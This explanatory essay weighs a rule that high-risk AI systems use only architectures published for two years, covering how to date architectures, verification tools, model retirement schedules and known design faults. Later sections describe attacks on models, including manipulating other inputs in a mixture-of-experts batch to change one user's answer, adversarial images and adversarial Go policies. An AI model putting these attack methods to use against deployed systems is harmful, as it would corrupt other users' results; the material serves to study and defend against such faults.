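# Choosing proven or new architectures for high-risk AI systems, and the rule that a design should be published for two years before use

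## What the rule says and why engineers prefer proven designs

Anyone who builds an AI model has to choose its architecture, meaning the kinds of layers it has and how they connect, before training it. In most uses, a poor choice wastes money or time. Where errors can injure or wrong someone, the usual engineering advice is to pick a design with a track record, and one rule of thumb is that the design should have been public for two years before it is used.

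Suppose a company that sells hospitals software for spotting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays is choosing between two designs. One is a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters and has been a standard choice for image recognition since 2012. The other appeared in a research paper four months ago. In the company's own tests, the newer design catches 95 of every 100 collapsed lungs and the older one catches 93. But engineers can look up most of the ways convolutional networks fail, and they would find almost nothing about how the newer design fails. It is not obvious whether catching two more collapsed lungs in every hundred makes up for that. The two-year rule settles the choice, because the company could not use the newer design for another twenty months.

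### Architecture, weights and the other terms

An architecture cannot read an X-ray without trained weights, the numbers the model uses to calculate its output. A typical convolutional layer might have 64 filters, each with a 3 × 3 grid of weights for every one of 64 input channels, plus one offset per filter. That makes 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 + 64 = 36,928 numbers. The architecture determines only how many there are and where they go. Training sets their values, so two models can share an architecture and have entirely different weights.

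Training turns an architecture into a working network, and the training recipe can greatly affect how well the network performs. The recipe consists of the data, the objective (the measure of error that training reduces), the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the settings. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest for programs that prove properties of neural networks. The test cases include two networks with the same architecture, called CNN-7, trained on the same collection of small photographs. Their recipes differed in how large a change to each pixel the finished network was meant to withstand. The network trained for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range classified 83.54% of unaltered test images correctly, and the one trained for 8/255 classified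 57.19% correctly, a difference that a buyer could not have predicted from the architecture alone.

A high-risk system is one whose errors can seriously harm someone's health, safety or rights. The EU AI Act defines its own "high-risk" category by criteria that do not always match this definition. Safety engineers use a related term, safety-critical, for systems such as flight controls and ventilators. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the gap between neural networks and that field's expectations. An error rate of 5% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, counts as excellent, while critical subsystems in conventional safety engineering reach failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The two figures measure different things, so their ratio means little, but the report's committee considers the gap essentially impossible to close through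 statistical learning alone. Any neural network, old or new, is therefore proven only in a relative sense.

A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system goes wrong. Some failure modes come from the design and others from the data. A design that shrinks every image in its early layers can lose the hairline edge of a small collapsed lung, however well it is trained. If the training images include none from a certain brand of scanner, both of the company's candidates may do badly on that scanner. A design's track record is mainly evidence about the failures that come from the design. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* makes the general point that how a system is built determines how it fails and which safeguards it needs, though RAND uses "architecture" more broadly, to include hosting and connections to other software.

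### The wording and origin of the two-year rule

Under the rule, an architecture should have been public for at least two years before anyone uses it in a high-risk system. The requirement applies only to the architecture, so a company could train new weights and ship them within a week if the architecture was old enough. A four-month-old architecture would not qualify, however much it had been tested. This makes the rule age-based; an adoption-based rule would instead consider how many users the architecture has.

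The natural place to look for the rule's source is advice on model selection, under "maintainability". Standard Intelligence, which publishes guidance on complying with the EU AI Act, has assessors score a candidate model as strong, adequate or weak on maintainability and five other criteria: documentability, testability, auditability, bias detectability and determinism. The maintainability score depends on whether a team can retrain or recalibrate the model after monitoring finds a problem without triggering an assessment for "substantial modification", and whether the model's behaviour stays stable across small updates. Logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) score well because extra data shifts them predictably. Deep neural networks score worse because a small change in the data can change their behaviour a lot. The methods that score well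 are old, but age is not part of the criterion, and an equally stable method published last month would score just as well.

Other guidance deals with how well an architecture fits its use, or with types of architecture. Criterion 72 in the Australian Government's *Statement 20*, part of a standard for public-sector AI, links the choice of architecture to the data, the system's operation and requirements such as risk thresholds. ISO (2023), in its standard 24029-2 on formal methods for neural networks, has a clause on which types of network those methods apply to. The Ford Foundation's buyers' guide, *product design development and maintenance*, is closer to the rule. It treats a vendor's claim to be "completely new" as a red flag, because such a product may not reflect lessons the field has already learned. Its example is a product that predicts children's school performance from large amounts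 of personal data, even though earlier research had found that large models did no better than a simple regression on a few data points.

The closest comparable rule that gives a number comes from ordinary software. In *Choose Boring Technology* (2015), the engineer Dan McKinley counts service-discovery software (programs that let the parts of a system find one another) as a gamble if it has existed for a year or less, but he does not explain why the threshold is one year. The two-year period appears to have no published derivation either, which makes it a convention.

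### The argument for a track record

A convention can still be good if the reasons behind it hold, and McKinley's essay explains those reasons clearly for software. In the essay, each company has about three "innovation tokens". Choosing an unfamiliar technology uses one, while choosing a "boring" technology such as the database MySQL or the language Python uses none. Some boring technology is also bad, and McKinley warns against it. People understand what good boring technology can do and, more importantly, how it fails. Even technology that has existed for decades has faults nobody suspects, but new technology has far more of them. Even *against innovation tokens* (2024), an essay opposed to the idea, acknowledges that it has become part of programmers' everyday vocabulary.

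Carried over to model architectures, the argument rests on several separate premises, and some are better than others.

More people have usually looked for faults in an older design, which matters most for rare faults. If a fault shows up in one X-ray in 10,000, a company that tests 2,000 images has only an 18% chance of seeing it even once (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰). A hundred teams that each test 2,000 images would expect to see it about twenty times in total. This assumes that the teams use different images, recognise the fault and tell others about it. A design's age doesn't guarantee any of this, because a design published ten years ago but never used has had very little scrutiny.

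Once a fault is public, people work on remedies, and whoever picks the older design gets those too. One well-known fault of image networks is that a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice can change the answer. The National Academies give the example of AlexNet, the convolutional network whose 2012 results made deep learning popular, which mistook an altered picture of a school bus for an ostrich. Developers now have training methods that build in some resistance. For a CNN-7 network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255, a verifier could prove for 66.04% of test images that the answer was correct and would remain so under any change within that limit. Attackers keep developing subtler changes, however, and the National Academies consider successful defence still difficult. A company that picks an older design may therefore get only a partial remedy, but it will have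 some idea of how much protection the remedy gives.

An architecture reaches a hospital as software, and new software has bugs. The VNN-COMP contest illustrates this with programs that verify neural networks, though not with the networks themselves. Agate, an early implementation by a single developer, returned 955 results in the regular track that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A last-minute bug in the step that writes out counterexamples contributed to this, and the developer has since fixed it and extended the tests. But older tools were not always more reliable. nnenum, which its creator described in a 2021 paper, had 58 such results, while Vibecheck, built in two months with an AI coding assistant, had none and came second overall. Age reduces bugs only if people use the time to test the software.

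nnenum and Vibecheck come from the same group at Stony Brook University, so the newer tool had experienced people behind it, and what the staff know is a further reason for preferring established designs. McKinley's point is that every technology brings baggage: someone has to monitor it, write tests for it and understand it well enough to repair it. At the online marketplace Etsy, McKinley's former employer, engineers built a feature called activity feeds on the company's existing tools, although a newer database might have made the job easier. Use of the feature then grew twentyfold over several years while nobody touched it, because the shared platform underneath was already in good hands. This is a strong reason to prefer a familiar design, but it has little to do with publication dates. A ten-year-old architecture is new to a company that has never run it.

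### What verification tools can handle

Older designs also have better testing tools. Standard Intelligence makes testability a separate criterion, based on whether standard evaluation methods exist for the architecture and are sufficient for the risk. Neural-network verifiers are the clearest example of how tool support depends on the design.

A verifier takes a trained network, a set of possible inputs and a property that the outputs should have. It looks for a proof that the property holds for every input in the set, or for a counterexample, and sometimes runs out of time. For the X-ray software, the set might be every image x in which no pixel differs by more than a limit ε from an image x₀ that the network labels "collapsed lung", and the property might be that every image in the set gets that same label. Ordinary testing cannot establish this because there are far too many such images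 to try.

The simplest method computes the range of possible values for each neuron, layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − 3b + 1, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its lowest possible value is 2(0.4) − 3(0.3) + 1 = 0.9, and its highest is 2(0.6) − 3(0.1) + 1 = 1.9. The network then applies a ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero, which leaves this range unchanged. The property is proved if, after the last layer, the lowest possible score for "collapsed lung" is above the highest possible score for every other label. The leading tools compute tighter ranges and split the problem into cases when the ranges are too loose to settle it.

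Every kind of layer needs its own rule for computing ranges, which someone has to derive and program. This is easy for ReLU layers but harder for attention, the central operation of the transformer architecture, because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and then applies exponentials to the result.

The tools in the 2026 contest differ accordingly. Bright supports fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. nnenum gained some support this year for residual connections, shortcuts that carry a layer's input around it and that convolutional networks have commonly had since 2015. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, and PyRAT also support transformers. Eleven teams entered, against the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, recorded a year earlier. The results of Ladner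 and colleagues on four of the benchmarks show how support thins out:

| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Tools with results (of 13) | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | Fully connected, ReLU | 13,000 | 13 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | Convolutional with residual connections | 2.5–3.8 million | 9 | 80% |
| ViT (small photographs) | Vision transformer, 2–3 layers | 68,000–76,000 | 6 | 61.5% |
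| VGGNet16 (ImageNet photographs) | Convolutional | 138 million | 4 | 100% |

The two middle rows make the best comparison, because the designers of both benchmarks removed the images that a simple method could prove. The convolutional networks are more than thirty times the size of the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN did better on them. Part of its 80% consists of counterexamples, which the transformer benchmark almost entirely lacks. Of the 167 convolutional cases where no tool found a counterexample, it proved 127, or 76%, against 61.5% for the transformers. The comparison is still rough, because the networks also differ in training. (One tool, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 transformer cases, but the benchmark has too few counterexamples to be a good check on whether such answers are right.) The results in the table don't simply follow the age of the architecture. VGGNet16, in the last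 row, is a convolutional design from 2014, and only four tools had any success with it, presumably because of its size.

The transformers in the table are also much smaller and less accurate than anything a hospital would buy. To make verification possible, the benchmark's designers cut them to two or three layers and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to analyse. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Vision transformers date from 2020, so they met the two-year rule in 2022, but four years later the proof tools still handle only very small versions.

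Mamba, a design for text and other sequences, is a similar case. It appeared in December 2023, so it passed the two-year mark at the end of 2025. Xie and Alanwar (2026) explain in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* that sound verifiers for sequence models unroll the input step by step, so longer inputs take more computation. In November 2026, they published guarantees for Mamba and some related designs that take the same amount of computation at any input length. Training with these guarantees worked better for some designs than for others. On one task, small models of a related type called minGRU kept more than 80% accuracy in every run, while Mamba fell below 78% in two runs out of three.

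Proving a property of a large language model for every possible input is infeasible, however old the design, unless the inputs have some structure that a tool can exploit. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ different inputs of just ten tokens.

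Tool support therefore favours the X-ray company's convolutional network, provided the network is small enough. That support depends on the network's particular layers and size, so the company can check it directly by running the tools on both candidates, which is a much better test than the publication date.

### The case for the newer design

A newer design may be safer than a proven one. AlexNet was new in 2012, when it recognised images far more accurately than any earlier method, and deep learning went on to cut the error rate on ImageNet from 26% to under 3%, according to a National Academies report. A company that distrusted new designs on principle would have kept using a much less accurate one while it waited. A proven design's good record may also fail to carry over to new conditions. The same report describes a drone controller that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss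 racing champion by half a second, but lost easily to human champions after a small change to the track. A convolutional network that has worked well for years on holiday photographs, or on another hospital's patients, could likewise perform poorly in a new setting. *against innovation tokens* objects that McKinley's scheme assumes everyone knows which technologies are innovative and that these are inherently costly. The first assumption is especially doubtful for architectures. The company's four-month-old design might be a convolutional network with one altered layer, in which case most of the design would be much older than four months and much of the old record would still apply.

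## Working out how old a design is

When a developer alters one layer of a convolutional network, that layer is newer than the rest of the design. The parts of a complete AI system vary more in age, because developers replace its weights, training recipe and software at different times. Anyone who applies the two-year rule has to date the parts separately and then decide which part's age counts.

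### What to date

Six parts of a system can have different dates:

- The architecture family, such as convolutional networks or transformers. The paper that introduced the family gives the date.
- Changes to the family's standard building blocks, such as a new kind of attention. A model's configuration file usually lists them, and the references in its technical report lead back to where each one first appeared.
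- Input processing. For a language model this includes the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens. For the X-ray network it includes the steps that resize each image and correct its brightness.
- The training recipe, especially the optimiser and the data.
- The weights, which are as old as the release of that exact version.
- The software and hardware that run the model, including low-level routines for a particular chip.

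Only the dates of the family and the block changes count towards the two-year rule. The other dates still belong in the record, because a two-week-old chip routine can contain bugs however old the architecture is.

A combination of parts should be dated separately from the parts themselves. In 2025, Qiu and colleagues added gates that multiply attention's output by learned values between 0 and 1. Later that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a form of attention that uses only selected tokens. *Gated Sparse Attention* combined the two in January 2026. Dating only the parts would start the two-year period in 2025, before anyone had published anything about how they behave together.

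The rule applies to a design's age on the day the system goes into use. A company starting an eighteen-month development project can therefore pick a design that is six months old and still comply at launch.

### Which event starts the clock

A design can be published several times. LatentMoE, a way of organising very large language models, first appeared in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), a December white paper on a family of models. Its own paper, *LatentMoE* (2026), followed in January. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the report on a finished model that uses it, came out in April. For a system due to go live on 1 February 2028, LatentMoE meets the two-year rule if its age is counted from either of the first two documents, but not if it is counted from the April report.

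Counting from peer review can move the date further. Mamba's peer-reviewed version came out in October 2024, ten months after the preprint, so from December 2025 to October 2026, whether Mamba met the two-year rule depended on which version a company counted from. Peer review is also a poor starting point because only a few reviewers read the paper, usually without running the code. Companies describe many designs only in their own reports, so those designs would never meet the rule.

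Anyone can read about a design in a preprint, but reading about it doesn't test it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) points readers to published code "to specify the details unambiguously", which suggests that the written description leaves gaps. People can also use a model before its design is fully described. Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was available to customers from 16 July 2026, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) left further details of the architecture to a technical report, which came out with the weights about eleven days later. Until then, outsiders could find faults in the model's answers but had little to help them trace a fault to the design.

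The best date to count a design's age from is the first day outsiders had both a full description and code they could run, because from then on they could look for faults and explain them. The date of first serious use is also worth recording, but it is evidence of adoption, and people will disagree about what counts as serious.

### A worked example: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Suppose the X-ray company also wants a language model to draft the report for each image, and is considering Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them at a time. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Sebastian Raschka compares the model's layers with those of K3 and of Kimi Linear, a much smaller Moonshot model from 2025. The table shows how old each part was on 5 December 2026. To pass,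 a part had to be public by 5 December 2024.

| Level | Part | First public | Age | Two-year rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Transformer | 2017 | 9 years | Passes |
| Family | Mixture of experts | 2017 | 9 years | Passes |
| Block change | DeepSeek Sparse Attention (24 of 93 layers) | September 2025 | 14 months | Fails until September 2027 |
| Block change | Kimi Delta Attention (69 of 93 layers) | October 2025 | 13 months | Fails until October 2027 |
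| Block change | LatentMoE | December 2025 | 11 months | Fails until December 2027 |
| Block change | Attention residuals | March 2026 | 8 months | Fails until March 2028 |
| Arrangement | This combination of layers | November 2026 | 1 month | Fails until November 2028 |
| Input processing | MoonViT-V2 image encoder | July 2026 | 4 months | Would fail |
| Training recipe | Per-Head Muon optimiser | July 2026 | 4 months | Would fail |
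| Training recipe | Training data | Undisclosed | Unknown | Impossible to date |
| Weights | K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 1 month | Would fail |
| Software | Caching code for Kimi Delta Attention | July 2026 | 4 months | Would fail |
| Software and hardware | Support for Huawei's Ascend chips | November 2026 | 1 month | Would fail |

"Would fail" marks parts that the rule does not cover. Depending on the row, the same model either passes by seven years or will not pass for almost two more years.

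The date of a design's family is easy to find. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) cites the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) traces sparse expert layers to a paper by Shazeer and colleagues from the same year. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts, 16 out of 896 in K3. LatentMoE first compresses the numbers that represent the token, from 7,168 to 3,584 in K3, so each expert needs less compute. NVIDIA compared a standard model that had 128 experts, 6 of them active, to a LatentMoE model that compressed the numbers to a quarter as many and had 512 experts, 22 of them active. The 2017 date gives no information about the compression or about how well a router handles hundreds of experts.

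It is debatable whether "transformer" is even the right label. In the original transformer, attention compares each token with others across the whole text. Kimi Delta Attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, and it accounts for 69 of the 93 layers, or 74%. In K3 the other 24 layers still looked back over everything. In K3.1 Pro they use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which a small "indexer" first scores every earlier token *s* for its relevance to the current token *t*:

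I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ × ReLU(qⱼ · kₛ)

Here each *j* is one of a few scoring units, qⱼ and kₛ are short lists of numbers calculated from the two tokens, and wⱼ is the importance of that unit for the current token. If two units have products of 3 and −2 and importances of 0.5 and 0.8, the score is 0.5 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.5, because a negative product counts as zero. The layer then attends only to the highest-scoring tokens. In K3.1 Pro that is at most 2,048 tokens, or one in 512 for a full input of about a million. If the indexer gives a low score to the line in a patient's notes that mentions an earlier lung operation, these 24 layers will not attend to that line at that step, although the running summaries may still include it. The 2017 design had no step that could drop a line in this way.

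Some dates are harder to establish. Raschka treats attention residuals, which let a layer draw on the outputs of earlier layers in learned proportions, as already part of Kimi Linear. That would date them to October 2025. But *Depth Memory* (2026) cites a separate March 2026 paper on them by the Kimi team, and the table uses the later date because that paper is about the component itself. The layout of K3's full-attention layers is older than K3. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), K3 places these 24 layers in the same pattern as Kimi Linear, at every fourth layer plus the last.

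The training recipe and software are as new as the blocks. Moonshot trained an earlier model with the MuonClip optimiser, which *Kimi K2* (2025) introduced in July 2025. A year later, K3 came with another variant, Per-Head Muon. NVIDIA, which also hosts K3, notes that the model card does not disclose the pretraining datasets or how Moonshot collected them. Moonshot had to write new caching code because Kimi Delta Attention does not suit the usual method. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) lists attention routines and a communication library for the experts among the software published with the weights. A hospital running K3.1 Pro on Huawei chips would be using support that Huawei announced only around the November release.

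The rows on block changes are the ones to use for the two-year rule, because they describe the model's actual layers and connections. Dating only the family would allow almost any language model, including one released yesterday.

### Designs that nobody outside has seen

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the architectures of their main models, so the two-year rule, taken literally, permanently excludes all of them. A buyer could use a model's release date instead, which shows that the design existed by then and that customers have used it since. But that date doesn't help with the next version, because nobody outside the company can tell whether the architecture has changed.

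A buyer could easily misjudge the age of a design such as K3.1 Pro's. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", which sounds like more training on the same design. Raschka could show that 24 layers had changed because Moonshot publishes the model's details. If Moonshot had kept them secret, a careful buyer would probably have given K3.1 Pro the same date as K3.

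McKernon, Glasser and colleagues propose a partial remedy in *AI Model Registries* (2024). Developers of the most capable models would have to register them with a national government before deployment. Each entry would include a high-level description of the architecture, which developers would confirm or update twice a year. Because the registry would be confidential, a regulator could roughly date a design but a hospital could not, and outside researchers, whose scrutiny is the reason for waiting, could not examine it. They would also be excluded if a supplier disclosed the design to one customer under a secrecy agreement. Such an agreement is still worth having, particularly if it obliges the supplier to announce changes, but the entry for the architecture's public age should remain "undisclosed".

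### Hosted models that retire too soon

Many customers use a model on the provider's servers without having its weights, so they lose access when the provider switches it off. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent page. Each model's age is counted from the date in its name.

| Model | Date in name | Shutdown | Age at shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months |
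| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 14 months |
| GPT-4o (August version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 16 months |

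Of the eleven retired Claude models with a date in their names, only Haiku 3 lasted two years. A company that waited two years before using it would have had 44 days until its retirement, which Anthropic announced 16 days before the wait ended. The same company would have had about five months to use GPT-4o.

Newer models may last longer, but their providers promise little. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and has committed not to retire it before 9 November 2027. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* reports that most of its models have been deprecated after about a year. In late 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed earliest shutdown dates about a year after release for its 2.0 and 2.5 models. Google's *Model versions* lists no retirement date yet for Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026.

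Model providers give little notice of a retirement compared with the time it takes to revalidate a medical product. Anthropic gives at least 60 days. OpenAI's policy is at least six months for generally available models, yet it announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. When a model is retired, customers also lose the versions they fine-tuned from it. OpenAI can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Amazon's Bedrock service sets its own dates for Claude models, so a buyer should check the schedule of the platform it uses.

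A two-year minimum age for the model itself would therefore rule out most hosted models for as long as they are available. A company that wants to use the same old model for years needs weights it can keep or a contract that guarantees access.

### When a change restarts the clock

Developers modify designs constantly, so if every edit restarted the two-year wait, no design would ever qualify. A workable test is to load the old model's weights into the modified design, without further training, and run both versions on the same inputs. If the outputs match to within rounding error, only the software has changed and the architecture keeps its starting date. If the outputs differ, or the new design needs weights that the old model lacks, the changed part and the overall arrangement of parts both get new starting dates.

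By this test, moving K3.1 Pro to Huawei's chips does not change the architecture's date, provided the outputs match. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a less obvious case. DeepSeek took an existing model and added sparse attention through continued training, with no other change to the architecture. The sparse attention's indexer has weights that the older model lacked, so the attention layers get a new date, regardless of how much of the old network remains. The 24 altered layers in K3.1 Pro get a new date for the same reason.

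Size needs an exception, because the weights of a small model never fit a larger one. If the X-ray company widened a layer from 64 filters to 80, it would be unreasonable to call the result a new architecture. One option is to let a design keep its date as long as its size stays within ten times that of a version already in public use. Under this limit, K3 could not use Kimi Linear's date, since it is 58 times larger (2.8 trillion parameters against 48 billion). That seems right, given that Moonshot describes routing and optimisation as "first-order challenges" when so few of the experts are active. Each new version has to be compared with the one whose date it claims. Otherwise a developer could make a model 125 times larger by enlarging it fivefold three times, with each step staying within the limit.

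The factor of ten is as arbitrary as the two years. The test is also too strict about small changes. Replacing ReLU with a slightly smoother function alters the outputs and restarts the two-year period, though it probably adds little risk. The test can also overlook how the system will be used. Sparse attention that selects up to 2,048 tokens drops nothing from a 1,500-token input, so a company that only sends short notes has less reason to worry about the new step than restarting the two-year period would suggest.

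A more serious weakness is that the test does not account for retraining. A model with an unchanged architecture and entirely new training data keeps its old date, even if it behaves quite differently. Running the test also requires both sets of weights, so customers of a closed model cannot do it and have to rely on the provider to tell them what has changed.

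## Failures that new architectures hid, and when they were found

Knowing a design's age is useful only if researchers tend to find its serious faults over time, and the two-year rule assumes that two years is usually long enough. One way to check is to measure the discovery lag for known faults, which is the time from the design's publication to the first public report of the fault. For seven well-known faults, the lags range from two months to seven years, and researchers reported only two within two years. Five of the faults come from the architecture, and the other two persisted when researchers tried a different architecture.

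### Small shifts in convolutional networks

A convolutional network applies the same filters all over an image, so its designers expected it to recognise an object wherever it appeared. If the object moves by one pixel, each filter's output should also move by one pixel and the answer should stay the same. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested this on 1,000 photographs. They placed a shrunken photograph on a black background and moved it by one pixel, a change that nobody would notice. One copy of ResNet-50, a popular convolutional design from 2015, changed its answer 29% of the time. When they moved an ordinary crop by one pixel, it changed its answer 14% of the time. For another copy with the same architecture but different weights, the rates were 20% and 6%, so training affects how bad the fault is.

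The cause is subsampling, in which a network saves computation by keeping a filter's output only at, say, every second position. If a filter responds only when a feature is exactly at its centre, the network detects the feature on even-numbered pixels and misses it on odd-numbered ones. After repeated subsampling, one network in the study kept only one position in 60 in each direction, so its output was guaranteed to stay the same for only one in 3,600 possible shifts (60²). Simoncelli and colleagues had warned about this effect in 1992, twenty years before AlexNet.

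Azulay and Weiss found that blurring a layer's output before subsampling and training on more varied positions each only partly fix the fault. To measure it on its own images, the X-ray company could shift each one by a pixel and count how many answers change.

### Attention sinks and artefact tokens in transformers

Attention gives each token a weight through a function called softmax, which makes the weights add up to one:

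weight of token i = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the token's relevance score. Because the total weight is fixed, all of it must be assigned to some tokens even when none are relevant. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that Llama-2 and other language models put a large share of the weight on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those are, and named these tokens attention sinks.

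Sinks cause trouble only when they are removed. Suppose a sink scores 5 and two other tokens score 0. The sink gets 98.7% of the weight and the others get about 0.7% each. Without the sink, the others would get 50% each, about 75 times as much as before. A developer can remove the sink by keeping only the latest tokens of a long conversation to save memory. Xiao and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. With only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, a Llama-2 model had a perplexity of 5,158. With the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position matters more than their content. The effect was much smaller in some models. Falcon-7B's perplexity was 17.90 without the first tokens and 12.12 with them.

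Vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token, have a related fault. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that about 2% of the tokens in DINOv2, an image model from Meta, had values roughly ten times as large as the rest. These artefact tokens mostly come from plain background, where a patch looks like its neighbours. The model seems to discard the detail of such patches and use their tokens to store information about the whole image. A simple classifier could work out a normal token's position 41.7% of the time, but an artefact token's position only 22.8%. Artefact tokens were better for identifying the type of aircraft in a photograph, with 79.1% accuracy against 17.1% for normal tokens.

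This might matter to the X-ray company, because a collapsed lung leaves a dark area with no lung markings, and a model could treat that area as plain background. The experiments used everyday photographs, so the company would have to check whether X-rays cause the same problem. An ordinary accuracy test might not reveal it. Darcet and colleagues removed the artefacts by adding blank tokens, called registers, for the model to use as storage. This raised DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy only from 84.3% to 84.8%, but raised its score for locating objects on one benchmark from 35.3 to 55.4. The locating score of another model, OpenCLIP, fell slightly.

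Later work has changed both the remedy and the description of the fault. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the artefacts to particular neurons and edits those neurons' activations to remove the artefacts without retraining. Among the DINOv2 models, Darcet and colleagues had seen artefacts only in the three largest sizes. In 2026, more than five years after vision transformers were introduced, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, by Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, reported artefacts in some small models of other kinds. It also reported that some tokens attract unusual amounts of attention without having unusually large values, whereas Darcet and colleagues had treated the two properties as one.

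### Other users' inputs in a mixture of experts

Servers usually process several users' inputs together in a batch. In a mixture of experts, many implementations limit how many tokens each expert can take from the batch:

limit per expert = k × C × N / n

N is the number of tokens in the batch, n the number of experts, k the number of experts per token and C an allowance for uneven demand. With 96 tokens, 8 experts, 2 experts per token and an allowance of 1.6, each expert takes at most 38 tokens. Once an expert is full, later tokens skip it or go to another one. One user's answer can therefore depend on what other users sent in the same batch.

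Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, demonstrated this on Mixtral, an open model, after adding such a limit to it. By controlling the other seven inputs in a batch, they changed the model's answer to 1 + 1 from 2 to 1. They call it a toy experiment. The model initially gave the right answer a probability of only 25.9%, and the standard version of Mixtral has no limit, so it is not vulnerable to this attack.

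The attack stopped working when each expert could take at least half the batch, or when the researchers shuffled the order of the inputs. Only removing the limit on each expert's share of the batch guarantees protection, and this takes some extra memory and computation. A hospital that uses a hosted mixture of experts cannot see these settings, so it would have to ask the provider about them.

### Copying in state-space models

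State-space models such as Mamba summarise the text so far in a memory of fixed size, so the computation per token stays constant however long the text is. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved that such a model needs roughly L × log₂D bits of memory to copy a random text of L tokens from a vocabulary of D. If its memory falls short of this by more than one bit, it fails over half the time. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so a memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers can hold about 2,050 random tokens.

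Real text has patterns that a model can compress, so the proof alone does not show how much the limit matters in practice. Jelassi and colleagues therefore gave trained models a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. When the book had 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. In another test, the larger Mamba models copied text badly even though they had enough memory to store it. Yet Mamba predicted ordinary text slightly better than transformers of the same size, so the usual measure of quality did not reveal the weakness.

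The order of the input also mattered. Small state-space models found the right item every time when the query came before the text, because they could ignore everything that didn't match. A company using such a model to search patient notes might get better results by putting the question first.

Jelassi and colleagues published these results two months after Mamba appeared. The limit follows almost directly from the fixed memory, which may explain why they found it so quickly.

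### Faults that a different architecture did not fix

Altered images that fool a network, such as the school bus that AlexNet classified as an ostrich, are called adversarial examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported them at the end of 2013 in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and could make one from every image they tried. For AlexNet, the average change was about 0.65% of the brightness range. Szegedy and colleagues also produced adversarial examples for fully connected networks and simple linear classifiers, so the fault is not limited to convolutional networks.

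*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the fault mainly to networks behaving in a largely linear way. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels with weights of about 0.01, changing every pixel by 1/255 of the brightness range in the most harmful direction moves the total by about 2 (50,176 × 0.01 / 255). No single change is visible, but together they can change the answer. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another with a different architecture or different training data, so the X-ray company could not escape the fault by switching designs.

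The Go program KataGo has a fault that looked as if it might come from its convolutional network. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to exploit KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. These programs won more than 97% of games against it at settings where it plays better than any human. KataGo does not detect that a large ring of its own stones is about to be captured. Human experts have learned to beat it in the same way, although the attacking programs lose to amateurs.

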